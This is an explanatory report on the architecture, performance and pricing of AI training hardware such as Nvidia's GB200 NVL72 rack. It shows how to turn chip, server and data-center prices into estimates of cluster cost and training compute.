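# The cost and performance of AI training hardware, and what they imply for training compute

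## What is an AI training system, and what does its price cover?

An AI training system is the collection of computers a company uses to train an AI model. Training means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs improve. For the largest models, this takes so much arithmetic that companies spread the work over thousands of specialised processors for weeks or months. These processors, called AI chips or accelerators, do many multiplications and additions in parallel. Nvidia's chips, which supply about two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity, are called GPUs because they descend from graphics processors, and Google's are called TPUs. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that chips and the time to run them account for 54% to 62% of spending at the leading AI companies with available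 breakdowns.

To estimate how much training a budget can buy, people outside those companies need to know what the hardware costs, which vendors seldom publish. Estimates are available, but they are often labeled just "price", which can mean the price of a bare chip, a full cabinet of chips, an hour's use, or an entire data center.

### From the chip to the data center

One example is Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack (cabinet) a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). Nvidia sells the whole rack as one product. Newer racks have much the same layers.

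Each GPU in the rack has two pieces of silicon, about 800 square millimetres each, that do the arithmetic. The manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, joins them in one package with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Memory speed matters because a chip can calculate only as fast as it receives data. *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a data page from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 186 gigabytes of usable HBM per GPU and a transfer rate of 8 terabytes a second to and from it.

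A GPU needs a CPU to run the operating system and feed it data, along with network cards, local storage and a power supply. The machine that combines all these is called a server. In the previous Nvidia generation, the usual server was a box with eight H100 GPUs. In the GB200 rack, each server is a flat drawer called a compute tray, with four GPUs and two CPUs.

Eighteen compute trays fill most of the rack. Nine trays of switches among them connect all 72 GPUs through Nvidia's NVLink, at 900 gigabytes a second per GPU in each direction. A large model does not fit in the memory of one chip, so engineers divide it among many chips, which must exchange partial results throughout training. NVLink also lets the GPUs pool their memory, which Nvidia says totals 13.4 terabytes.

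Such links are costly, and their cost depends on distance. Patel, Chu and Tseng (2024), in *GB200 Hardware Architecture*, count 5,184 copper cables in the rack. They estimate that optical links would instead have needed 648 transceivers at about $850 each. Nvidia would have paid some $550,000 for these parts and, at a gross margin of 75%, charged the customer $2.2 million. The transceivers would also have drawn nearly 20 kilowatts of extra power. Copper works only over short distances, which is one reason to crowd the chips together. This crowding raises the rack's power draw to roughly 120 kilowatts, compared with up to 12 for a rack of general-purpose servers and about 40 for a rack of air-cooled H100s. Air can't remove the heat at that density, so liquid has to flow through metal plates mounted on the chips.

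A further network, called the back-end network, joins racks into a cluster. It gives each GPU 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second, one-eighteenth of what NVLink provides inside the rack. Separate networks connect the cluster to storage and let operators manage the machines. Nvidia's reference design for GB200 clusters (2025) groups eight racks into a 1.2-megawatt unit and repeats the unit to reach 128 racks, with 9,216 GPUs, or more. A rack price may leave out the switches, optical cables and storage, which are mostly outside the compute racks. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the price for a very large buyer at $3.1 million for the rack alone and $3.9 million with networking, storage and other items.

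The data center houses the cluster and consists of the building, the substations that bring in electricity, backup generators (typically diesel), and the chillers that expel heat outdoors. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the cost of construction and computing equipment for OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at $32 billion. Data center size is usually measured in power. A GB200 GPU draws 1.2 kilowatts by itself, but SemiAnalysis counts 1.87 kilowatts once the GPU's share of the CPU, network cards and cooling is included.

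### Measuring the computation

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. A chip's speed is the number of FLOP it can do per second, written FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Some writers use "FLOPS" for the rate and "FLOPs" for the total, which makes the two easy to confuse.

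Speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but each operation less work, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the speed. The peak speeds of the GB200's GPU follow this rule exactly: 2,500 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, 5,000 trillion with 8-bit and 10,000 trillion with 4-bit. The chip would reach these speeds only if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time.

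There are two figures for peak performance. Nvidia's specifications list 720 petaFLOP/s at 8 bits for the whole rack (a petaFLOP/s is 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s), or 10 per GPU, which is twice the figure above. The larger number assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half the multiplications because the developer has set half the values in each small group to zero. Large training runs rarely use sparsity, so the "dense" figure, which doesn't assume it, is the right one for estimating them.

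Real runs fall well short of either peak because chips wait for data from memory, for results from other chips, and for calculations that have to happen in a fixed order. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a run achieves. In benchmarks that Patel and Nishball report, 128 H100s trained a model of GPT-3's size, and better software alone raised utilisation with 16-bit numbers from 34% to 54% between January and December 2024. With 8-bit numbers, utilisation was only 39.5% at the end of the year. Since the 8-bit peak is twice as high, switching to 8-bit numbers still made training about 1.5 times as fast, compared with the factor of 2 in the specification. Utilisation also depends on scale and circumstances. Meta achieved 41% when it trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,000 H100s, whereas benchmark runs of the same model on 576 to 2,304 chips stayed at about 54%.

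With these terms in place, training compute is a product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

A cluster of 100 GB200 GPUs training with 16-bit numbers has a combined peak of 100 × 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> = 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation it delivers 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s, which adds up to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP over a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs running ten times as long, or just under four months, would reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

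The relation matters legally in Europe because the AI Act attaches duties to models above certain amounts of training compute. The European Commission (2025) sets it out in an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* and asks developers for estimates accurate to within 30%. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its number format. In one of its examples, a language model with a billion parameters took 370,000 hours of H100 time to train. At a 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that gives about 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

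The guidelines also allow a method that doesn't require knowing the hardware. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (the fragments of text on which the model trains). A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore takes about 7.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. If a developer has published enough information for both methods, a reader can check one estimate against the other. Only the hardware method connects compute to money, because the number of chips is the developer's budget divided by the price per chip.

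### What people mean by the price

The lowest figure quoted for a chip is its production cost, which is what Nvidia pays to have it made. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates this cost for the B200, the GPU used in this rack. The total of about $6,400 includes $2,900 for memory and only $900 for the silicon that does the arithmetic. It excludes research and development, software, networking and Nvidia's profit. Reported selling prices run from $30,000 to $40,000, about five to six times the production cost.

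However, few buyers of a large system pay for loose chips. Nvidia sells mostly trays and boards to manufacturers that assemble them into servers and racks. The largest buyers, "hyperscalers" such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, can order finished racks in bulk from these manufacturers. The $3.1 million for a GB200 rack is a hyperscaler price. A university or young cloud company that orders less goes through a server brand or reseller, whose margin and support contract raise the price of the same hardware.

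List prices, which sellers advertise before any negotiation, are the easiest to find but among the least reliable guides to what a large customer pays. Launch prices are also unreliable because they go out of date. Epoch AI records a price of $34,000 for the H100 at its release in 2022. Patel and Nishball estimate that by August 2025 a server with eight H100s cost around $190,000, or less than $24,000 per GPU, including the rest of the server.

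Many companies rent instead and pay an hourly rate per chip. SemiAnalysis gives two hourly figures for the GB200. The first, $1.86, is a hyperscaler's cost of owning the chip, with hardware, electricity, data center space and the cost of capital spread over the hours of use. The second, $4.00, is a retail rental rate.

The broadest measure of price is the cost per gigawatt of data center capacity. The brokerage Bernstein estimated this at about $35 billion for GB200 systems in autumn 2025, as Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). The estimate is based on a cost of $5.9 million per rack, of which $3.4 million is for computing hardware and $2.5 million for physical infrastructure. Nvidia's own estimate was $50–60 billion, which Bernstein thought probably anticipated later, more expensive generations of hardware.

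Estimates of cost per gigawatt can also differ in which equipment's power they count and in whether the cost is up-front or annual. Bernstein's figures imply some 5,900 racks per gigawatt. At 124 kilowatts each, these would draw only about 0.73 gigawatts, so Bernstein's gigawatt evidently includes power for cooling and other equipment. Epoch AI's cost model counts only power for the computing equipment. It also gives an annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion per gigawatt, which spreads the hardware purchase over its working life and adds electricity, labour and taxes. A reader could mistake this for a much lower estimate of the up-front cost of $35 billion.

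Converted to a common basis, the figures for this one system look like this:

| Figure | Per GPU | Per 72-GPU rack |
|---|---|---|
| Production cost of the GPU | $6,400 | $0.46 million |
| Reported selling price of the GPU | $30,000–40,000 | $2.2–2.9 million |
| Assembled rack, hyperscaler's price | $43,000 | $3.1 million |
| Rack with networking and storage | $54,000 | $3.9 million |
| Rack with its share of building, power and cooling | $82,000 | $5.9 million |
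| One year's rental at the retail rate | $35,000 | $2.5 million |

A year's rental happens to cost about as much as the bare chip, so "$35,000 per GPU" could mean either.

Suppose a company announces $1 billion of new data center capacity, buildings included, and an analyst wants to know how many GB200 GPUs that is. At $82,000 per GPU, the answer is about 12,000. Dividing by a chip price of $35,000 instead gives nearly 29,000, which is 2.3 times too many, and dividing by the production cost gives 156,000, almost thirteen times too many. Training compute is proportional to the number of chips, so the estimate of training compute will be too high by the same factor. If the analyst who used the $35,000 price also applies Nvidia's 8-bit sparse rating to a run that uses 16-bit numbers, peak performance per chip will be four times too high as well, and the estimate of training compute will be more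 than nine times too high.

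## What do vendors say about their prices?

Between 2016 and 2020, Nvidia announced prices for the AI servers it sold under its DGX brand. It has never confirmed list prices for the NVL72 racks that large buyers now order. Outsiders therefore estimate prices from executives' remarks, rental rates, company accounts and reseller listings, though some listings are too low by a factor of ten.

### Announced server prices

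Nvidia launched its first AI server, the DGX-1, in April 2016 at $129,000. It contained eight P100 GPUs along with CPUs, storage and network cards. According to *NVIDIA Unveils the DGX-1 HPC Server* (Smith and Cutress, 2016), the P100 needed a new type of connector, and other manufacturers would not ship servers for it until early 2017. Until then the DGX-1 was the only way to buy the chip, and Smith and Cutress thought its high price included a premium for getting the chip early.

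Nvidia gave no price for the P100 alone. The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computer systems, estimated one by subtracting other costs from the system's price, although Marc Hamilton, an Nvidia vice president, had warned that this could lead to errors. It allowed $25,000 for the chassis, CPUs, memory, storage and networking, and $20,000 for software. That left $84,000, or $10,500 per GPU. Without the software allowance, the estimate would have been $13,000 per GPU.

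At the launch of the DGX-2 in 2018, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave its price as $399,000. The Next Platform's *Nvidia's DGX-2 System Packs An AI Performance Punch* attributes about $64,000 of this, again by subtraction, to the new switches that connected its sixteen V100 GPUs. For the next model, the DGX A100, NVIDIA (2020) gave only a minimum price, saying that systems would "start at $199,000" and that resellers would handle the sales.

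| System | Year announced | GPUs | Price announced by Nvidia | Per GPU, with its share of the server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX-1 | 2016 | 8 | $129,000 | $16,100 |
| DGX-2 | 2018 | 16 | $399,000 | $24,900 |
| DGX A100 | 2020 | 8 | from $199,000 | from $24,900 |
| DGX H100 | 2022 | 8 | none | – |
| GB200 NVL72 | 2024 | 72 | none | – |

The practice ended with the DGX H100. Unikos Hardware (2022) carried the announcement in Chinese, and the paragraph on availability gives a date, the third quarter of 2022, but no price. In the machine's datasheet, NVIDIA (2022) refers buyers to a sales representative.

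*Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2023), a widely read post about the H100 shortage, gives the most detailed public figure, drawing partly on anonymous conversations with cloud executives and researchers. It puts the DGX H100 at $460,000, including $100,000 for a mandatory support contract. Startups could get about $50,000 off through Nvidia's Inception programme. Comparable eight-GPU servers from other manufacturers cost $360,000 to $380,000 with support. A quote for the same DGX H100 could therefore be $360,000 or $460,000, depending on whether it includes the support contract.

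### Executives' remarks

Nvidia introduced Blackwell, the generation of chips in the GB200 rack, in March 2024. The company did not discuss prices at the launch (Fortune, 2024), but the next day Huang told CNBC that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

Huang soon qualified the figure. Pandaily's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Responds to AI Chip Pricing Issue* (2024) quotes him telling reporters that he was only trying to give a sense of the pricing, and that prices differ greatly between systems because customers' needs differ. "NVIDIA does not sell chips; we sell data centers," he added. A company spokesperson declined to comment when CFO Dive, a news site for finance executives, asked for more detail on chip prices.

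It is also unclear which product the range describes. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says Blackwell GPU to cost $30,000* assumed that Huang meant the B200, a single GPU. TrendForce's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Estimates Blackwell Chip Price* (2024) applied the range to the GB200, a module with two of these GPUs and a CPU. HSBC analysts estimated the module's price at $60,000 to $70,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell AI Superchips could cost up to $70,000* (2024), so Huang probably meant one GPU. Treating his figure as the module's price would halve the estimated price per GPU.

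Huang came closer to confirming a rack price at a January 2026 press session, covered in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang discusses the economics of inference, power delivery, and more* (2026). While explaining that technicians have to shut down a whole rack to replace one faulty part, he mentioned that the rack "costs about $3 million". That is close to HSBC's 2024 estimate and to the hyperscaler price of $3.1 million. But he gave the figure in passing, and he was talking about both the GB200 and its successor, the GB300. A Tom's Hardware source puts quotes for the GB300 rack at about twice those for the GB200.

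Huang sometimes says which way prices are moving without giving a number. In a conversation transcribed by the Milken Institute (2026), he said that GPUs sold four or five years earlier were "rising in price faster than good wine". Nvidia benefits if customers believe this, because they will pay more for a chip they expect to hold its value.

Huang has been more exact about software prices. In March 2024 he told financial analysts that a package for running language models cost $4,500 per GPU per year, according to the transcript in Climateer Invest's *NVIDIA GTC Financial Analyst Q&A March 19, 2024 Video and Transcript* (2024). That would be $324,000 a year for a 72-GPU rack, or about a tenth of the rack's price.

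Earnings reports and calls are another source, but they mainly cover revenue. For example, Nvidia's data center revenue was $4.28 billion for February to April 2023. The company also said it would have more supply in the second half of that year, but *Nvidia H100 GPUs* notes that it didn't say how much more. To calculate a price from revenue, an analyst needs the number of units sold from another source.

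### Reseller listings

Resellers publish prices, including for machines that Nvidia does not price. Smicro's European listing, *NVIDIA DGX H100*, gives a price of €396,160 before tax with a three-year warranty, but the machine is out of stock. Servermall's *NVIDIA DGX H100* lists one in stock for €268,875 before tax, including delivery. Smicro's price is 47% higher. Warranty and support may account for some of the gap, but the listings don't price them separately from the hardware.

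Other listings can't be right. *NVIDIA DGX H100 8x80GB Full Server System*, on the Canadian site of the reseller CDW, lists the eight-GPU machine with three years of support at $33,078.99, less than the $34,000 that Epoch AI records for a single H100 at its release. The decimal point may be one place off, since $330,790 would be believable.

A similar problem affects the GB200 rack. Uvation's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 AI Data Center* lists the complete rack, new and "in stock", for $300,000, about a tenth of the usual estimates. At that price, each of the 72 GPUs would cost less than $4,200, including its share of the CPUs, switches and cooling. The GPU alone costs an estimated $6,400 to produce, so nobody could supply new racks for $300,000 without a heavy loss.

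Uvation's ordering terms are another reason to doubt the $300,000 price. Buyers have to contact the company before ordering, submit a formal purchase order, and confirm the delivery schedule with staff. The price may be a placeholder, or it may be missing a zero.

Listings can also be too high. Fortune put the going price of chips in the Hopper line, which includes the H100, at an estimated $30,000 to $40,000 in early 2024, while some resellers were asking several times as much. The resellers' prices may reflect what a buyer in a hurry would pay for a few chips, but they're a poor guide to what a hyperscaler pays for thousands.

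Researchers have to rely on some second-hand prices. Epoch AI keeps a database of more than 180 AI accelerators. Its staff take each chip's performance from the manufacturer's datasheet, but they take release prices from other sources, such as news coverage and archives of hardware prices. The price is therefore usually the less reliable number in a ratio of performance to price.

### Other vendors and rental rates

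TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, wrote after the CNBC interview that neither Nvidia nor its rivals are known for announcing price ranges for AI chips, and that figures usually leak from hardware partners and the supply chain. AMD's Instinct accelerators, which compete most directly with Nvidia's GPUs, are therefore about as hard to price as Nvidia's chips. Even a leaked price for a Cerebras system would be hard to compare with the price of a GPU, because Cerebras builds each computer around a single chip nearly the size of a whole silicon wafer.

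For years Google rented out its TPUs through its cloud service but did not sell them, and Amazon offers its Trainium chips through its own cloud. Both companies publish hourly rates, but a chip that is never sold has no selling price to disclose, so an outsider has to work from the rental rate or from an estimate of what the parts cost.

According to TechRadar's *Top Nvidia graphics cards are on eBay now*, Nvidia offered access to a DGX system with A100 chips for $37,000 a month. If this was the price for one eight-GPU machine, the rent would exceed the DGX A100's starting purchase price of $199,000 in less than five and a half months. But rent also has to cover running costs and the months when a machine stands idle.

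### Why there is no price list

Nvidia mostly explains its prices by saying that its customers buy different things. Huang told the analysts that the company designs an entire data center and then breaks it into parts for sale. Customers may want different CPUs (Intel-type or Arm), different numbers of GPUs joined by NVLink, and different networks. CFO Dive reports a similar answer about Blackwell, that Nvidia divides these systems up differently from earlier products because they include NVLink, and that it would have prices for all the versions.

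Huang also said that pricing comes from "total cost of ownership", which is everything a customer spends to buy and run a system. On this view, the price depends partly on what the equipment saves the buyer. His example was a network that wastes 10% to 20% of a computer's capacity. That loss hardly matters for a $10,000 computer, but for a $2 billion computer it is worth $200–400 million, which Huang said would pay for an entire better network. A price for the chips alone would leave out much of what Nvidia is charging for.

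These reasons make a single price hard to state, but they don't fully account for Nvidia's silence. The company sold the DGX-1 in one configuration, so a single price was enough. The DGX A100 varied, so Nvidia announced a starting price. It could have done the same for the DGX H100, which was also a standard machine made only by Nvidia.

Observers put more weight on negotiation. Tom's Hardware expects that buyers as large as Amazon and Microsoft get huge discounts, while smaller customers may pay more than HSBC's estimates. If so, Nvidia has little reason to publish a price list, since it would give large buyers a starting point for bargaining and show small buyers how much extra they pay. In a shortage, price may not determine who gets the hardware. *Nvidia H100 GPUs* reports that Nvidia was raising prices somewhat in 2023, but that supply ultimately went to the customers it preferred.

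Nvidia also leaves much of the final price to other companies. When it launched the DGX-1, it told Smith and Cutress that it did not want to become a full-fledged server vendor. In 2018 it opened the design behind the DGX-2 to manufacturers such as Lenovo and Supermicro, and TOP500 (2018) expected this to allow lower prices than the original's $399,000. These manufacturers add their own components, margins and support. Warranties also differ, and Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets* cites a source who says many of the rack prices in circulation are what the assembler charges without a proper warranty.

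The assemblers may soon have less influence on the price. Nvidia reportedly plans to deliver fully assembled compute trays for the racks of its Vera Rubin generation, which follows Blackwell. Tom's Hardware says these trays could make up about 90% of a server's cost.

Memory and storage make up a growing part of the price. When Nvidia doubled the V100's memory to 32 gigabytes in 2018, it apparently did not charge its partners for the extra memory, according to The Next Platform. Buyers of Vera Rubin racks do pay for memory and storage. Tom's Hardware's source gives quotes of $5 million to $7 million per rack, including about $1 million of flash storage, and more expensive HBM also raises the price. Without the storage, a quote for the same GPUs would be 14% to 20% lower.

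## How is a price built up from parts and comparable products?

An analyst without a price list can estimate a price from a reported price for one chip or server, from the cost of the parts, or from the price of a similar product. These estimates can differ by a factor of two or more, mainly because Nvidia charges several times what its chips cost to make.

### Scaling up from one chip or server

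Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, wanted to know the up-front price of the clusters that trained dozens of large models. They call this the hardware acquisition cost. It covers the chips, the rest of the servers and the network between servers. Often they could find only a price for a single chip, so they multiplied it up:

acquisition cost = number of chips × price per chip × chip-to-server factor × server-to-cluster factor

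The chip-to-server factor accounts for the CPUs, the memory, the links between chips in the same server and the server maker's markup. It is the price of an eight-GPU DGX server divided by eight times the price of one GPU. For the A100, a server price of $199,000 and a chip price of $15,000 give 199,000 / (8 × 15,000) = 1.66. The factor is 1.69 for the V100 and 1.54 for the P100. The estimate for all other chips is the mean of these values, 1.64.

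The server-to-cluster factor adds the switches and cables that join the servers. In Nvidia's reference design for H100 clusters, this network takes about 19% of the total cost. Because that is a share of the total, the cost of the servers must be divided by 0.81, which is the same as multiplying it by about 1.23. The network's share rises to 20% in clusters of 4,096 GPUs or more, which need a third layer of switches. Multiplied together, the two factors come to 2.02, so a cluster costs about twice as much as its chips alone.

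Suppose a company builds a cluster of 25,000 A100s, and the only known price is the $199,000 at which Nvidia launched the DGX A100. That price already includes the whole server, so only the server-to-cluster factor applies:

- 25,000 chips / 8 per server = 3,125 servers
- 3,125 servers × $199,000 = $622 million
- $622 million / 0.81 = $768 million

The network accounts for $146 million of the total. Starting from the $15,000 chip and applying both factors gives $756 million. The two results have to agree because the A100's prices were used to calculate the factor of 1.64.

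The year of the chip price the analyst finds matters much more. Cottier and colleagues also record an A100 price of $12,500 for 2022, and Epoch AI cites reports of about $10,000 for 2023.

| Starting price | Estimated cost of a 25,000-chip cluster |
|---|---|
| DGX A100 server, $199,000 (2020) | $768 million |
| A100 chip, $15,000 (2020) | $756 million |
| A100 chip, $12,500 (2022) | $630 million |
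| A100 chip, $10,000 (2023) | $504 million |

The lower estimates are right for a later buyer only if the rest of the server became cheaper at the same rate as the chip. If the server still cost $199,000 in 2023, the true factor by then was 2.5.

Large buyers also negotiate discounts. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) applies the same two factors to hundreds of systems and then takes 15% off, which would lower the $768 million to about $650 million. The evidence for 15% is thin. That discount best reconciles the estimates with the costs owners have reported, but most of those owners are public bodies, and some of their contracts may include years of operation. Individual discounts vary widely. Analysts at Citi implied that Microsoft paid 33% less than other buyers, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory may have got close to 50% off the GPUs in its Summit supercomputer. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*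 gives a 90% confidence interval that extends about a factor of three either way. Cottier and colleagues give a narrower range for GPU clusters, a factor of two.

The evidence for the factor of 1.64 is weak. A value of 1.54 for the P100 implies a chip price of about $10,500, which is The Next Platform's estimate from the DGX-1. If that was the source, the 1.54 only reflects what The Next Platform assumed for other parts and software. Cottier and colleagues elsewhere list a P100 price of $5,699, for a version on a plug-in card, which would give a factor of 2.8. The DGX-2 doesn't fit well either. The same researchers record a V100 price of $11,458 for May 2018, so the server's sixteen V100s would have cost about $183,000, less than half of its $399,000 price. They let the factor range from 1.3 to 2.1 in their uncertainty analysis.

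Buyers can also choose a cheaper configuration. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy*, advise young cloud companies on what to cut from a typical quote for H100 servers. Choosing a mid-level CPU, half the ordinary memory and no specialised network processors lowers the price of a server from $270,000 to $256,400. The network offers larger savings. Nvidia's reference design puts the switches in separate racks, so every link has to be optical. Putting a switch in each server rack allows copper to replace at least half of the links, which cuts the cost of the back-end network by 34.8% but increases congestion. If the whole 19% in the reference design were back-end network, this change would lower the server-to-cluster factor from 1.23 to 1.15.

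### Do the factors hold for whole racks?

The chip-to-server factors from Cottier and colleagues are for servers with eight GPUs, while the GB200 rack has 72. At the hyperscaler price of $3.1 million, the rack costs $43,000 per GPU. Huang's range for a single GPU is $30,000 to $40,000. Its midpoint of $35,000 gives a factor of about 1.23, and its ends give 1.08 and 1.44. All three are below the lowest factor that Cottier and colleagues found. Multiplying $35,000 by 1.64 and by 72 GPUs would put the rack at $4.1 million, about a third above the hyperscaler price.

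The factor had already fallen to 1.38 with the H100. Epoch AI cites a 2023 breakdown in which eight H100s cost $195,000 and the complete server about $270,000. The factor seems to have fallen because GPU prices rose while the cost of the other parts did not. Everything other than the GPUs came to about $9,900 per GPU in the DGX A100, $9,400 in the H100 server and, at the midpoint of Huang's range, $8,000 in the GB200 rack. Over the same period, GPU prices more than doubled, from $15,000 to $35,000. For these three systems, then, adding $8,000 to $10,000 per GPU would work better than multiplying by 1.64. The comparison is rough because it uses Nvidia's launch price for one machine and a hyperscaler's price for another.

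The server-to-cluster factor of 1.23 has stayed more accurate. In Patel and Nishball's 2025 figures, a GB200 rack with networking, storage and other items costs 1.26 times as much as the rack alone. The same items raise the cost of an H100 server from $190,000 to $250,000, a factor of 1.32. Both factors include storage, which the 1.23 does not, so 1.23 is plausible for the network alone. The rack's design gives no reason to expect a large change, because each GPU still has its own 400-gigabit connection to the back-end network, as each H100 normally did.

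For a rack, it is safest to start from the price of the whole rack and apply only the server-to-cluster factor. This gives $3.8 million, close to the $3.9 million that Patel and Nishball report. Starting from a $35,000 chip and applying both factors gives $5.1 million. For a cluster of 25,000 GPUs, or about 347 racks, the two estimates would be $1.3 billion and $1.8 billion. A worse mistake is to treat the $43,000 per GPU as the price of a bare chip. Applying both factors would then count the CPUs, switches and cooling twice and bring the rack to $6.3 million.

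### Adding up the parts

A bill of materials lists everything that goes into a product, with a price for each item. The $6,400 production cost that Epoch AI gives for the B200 comes from such a list.

The GPU's 192 gigabytes of memory cost $2,900, at about $15 per gigabyte. For the silicon that does the arithmetic, Epoch AI starts from a price of $17,000 for a wafer, the disc from which TSMC cuts individual pieces called dies. The most likely share of working dies is 60%. Each GPU needs two, which Epoch AI estimates cost $900 together. This implies that a wafer holds about 63 dies, of which 38 work.

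Packaging, which joins the dies and the memory, has no public price, so Epoch AI derives one from TSMC's revenue. It estimates how much of that revenue comes from this kind of packaging and how much of that Nvidia pays, then divides the amount by 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell chips to get $1,100 per chip.

Failures in packaging add about $1,000 more. When a finished package fails its test, the dies and memory inside are lost. If 80% of packages pass, each good GPU takes 1.25 sets of dies and memory on average. A set costs $3,800, so the waste per good GPU is $3,800 / 0.8 − $3,800 = $950. This is one of the least certain items, with a range of $420 to $1,700. The remaining $500 or so covers the circuit board, power components, assembly and testing.

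To combine the uncertainties, Epoch AI gave each doubtful input a range, then repeatedly drew random values from those ranges and added them up. The total for the B200 came to between $5,700 and $7,300, a narrow range given that Nvidia publishes none of the inputs. A check on another chip gives the method some support. In April 2025, US export restrictions left Nvidia with a stock of H20s, a weakened chip for the Chinese market, and the company wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Inventory is valued at production cost, so Epoch AI divided the write-off by its own estimate of what an H20 costs to produce. The result, 600,000 to 700,000 chips, matches independent estimates of how many Nvidia was left with. The H20 is a simpler chip than the B200, but Epoch AI used the same method for both.

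The next step, from cost to price, is much less secure. Gross margin is the share of the price that remains after the cost of production, so:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

A chip that costs $6,400 to make sells for $25,600 at a margin of 75%, $32,000 at 80%, and $40,000 at 84%. Nvidia's company-wide margin, about 73%, would give only $23,700, well below the reported range of $30,000 to $40,000. Small errors in the margin change the price more as the margin rises. Going from 75% to 76% adds about $1,100, and going from 83% to 84% adds about $2,400.

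Nvidia doesn't publish a margin for the B200. Epoch AI estimated it at about 80% by comparing the production cost with reported selling prices, so using that margin to calculate the selling price would be circular. There is also no standard ratio of price to cost to use instead, as Epoch AI's estimates for several chips show.

| Chip | Production cost | Price | Price divided by cost |
|---|---|---|---|
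| Nvidia H20 | about $2,900 | $10,000–13,000 | 3.4–4.5 |
| Nvidia H200 | $3,480 | $22,000–30,000 | 6.3–8.6 |
| Nvidia B200 | $6,400 | $30,000–40,000 | 4.7–6.3 |
| Google TPU v7 | $4,600–5,500 | about $12,000 | 2.2–2.6 |

The H20 costs nearly as much to make as the H200 but sells for less than half the price. Nvidia had limited the H20's performance to comply with export rules, which reduced the chip's value to customers far more than it reduced the cost of making it. The H20 cost here is the write-off divided by 650,000 chips. Both prices are for 2025, and the H200 price is an average that includes the H100.

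The same gap appears in complete servers. Patel and Wong (2023) report in *AI Server Cost Analysis* that Nvidia sold the DGX H100 for about $270,000, with a gross profit of almost $190,000. The production cost was therefore around $80,000, less than a third of the price. They also itemise an ordinary server without GPUs, which costs a large buyer about $10,400. The manufacturer's margin on that server is only about $700, so its price can be estimated closely from what the manufacturer pays for parts.

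An analyst pricing a rack also has to decide whose costs to count. SemiAnalysis' *VR NVL72 BoM + Power* is a model that breaks Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack down level by level and prices every component. It divides the rack into six groups: computing modules, NVLink switching, trays, liquid cooling, circuit boards and their materials, and power delivery. The quantities are fairly easy to establish, for example 36 boards with two GPUs and a CPU on each, or 24 power supplies of 18.3 kilowatts. The prices take more work to find, and SemiAnalysis charges $10,000 for a licence to the model.

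Nvidia's own bill of materials would list a GPU at its production cost, while a bill for the company that buys the GPU and assembles the rack would list it at Nvidia's selling price. Morgan Stanley's list for the Vera Rubin rack uses the selling price, which is about $55,000 per GPU according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Rack Hit With 435% Memory Price Surge*. For 72 B200s, the total would be $0.46 million at production cost or roughly $2.5 million at Nvidia's selling price. Adding a 75% margin to a bill that already uses Nvidia's selling price would count Nvidia's profit twice.

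Bills of materials also go out of date quickly, mainly because of memory. Epoch AI estimates that HBM's share of component spending on AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. SemiAnalysis has since reported a sixfold rise in memory prices within a year, though HBM contract prices may not follow the general market. If the price of HBM doubled to $30 a gigabyte, the B200's production cost would rise from $6,400 to about $10,000, partly because failed packages would waste more expensive memory.

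### Comparing with a similar product

Google's TPUs had no selling price to scale up, so Cottier and colleagues compared each TPU with Nvidia GPUs. They made one estimate they expected to be too low and one they expected to be too high, and took a value in between. They did this for the TPU v4, for example, which Google was using in 2021.

The low estimate is based on what it costs to manufacture Nvidia's H100. They put this at $8,665 per GPU, including the GPU's share of the system around it. The TPU v4 has 28% of the H100's speed, so they multiplied by 0.28. They then had to allow for the difference in age. GPU performance per dollar had been improving by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 10<sup>0.14</sup> ≈ 1.38. The H100 came out in September 2022, about 1.2 years after the date they used for the TPU. The same speed would have been more expensive to produce at that earlier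 date, by a factor of 10<sup>0.14 × 1.22</sup> ≈ 1.48. With unrounded inputs:

$8,665 × 0.28 × 1.48 ≈ $3,570

To separate the chip from the rest of the system, they divided by the chip-to-server factor and got $2,203. (They give the factor as 1.64, but the published numbers imply 1.62.)

The high estimate for the TPU v4 is the price Google might have paid for an equivalent GPU, which includes Nvidia's profit. The closest match was the A100, which was priced at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, with a midpoint of $13,750. The TPU v4 has about 88% of the A100's speed, and multiplying the midpoint by that ratio reproduces the published estimate of $12,119.

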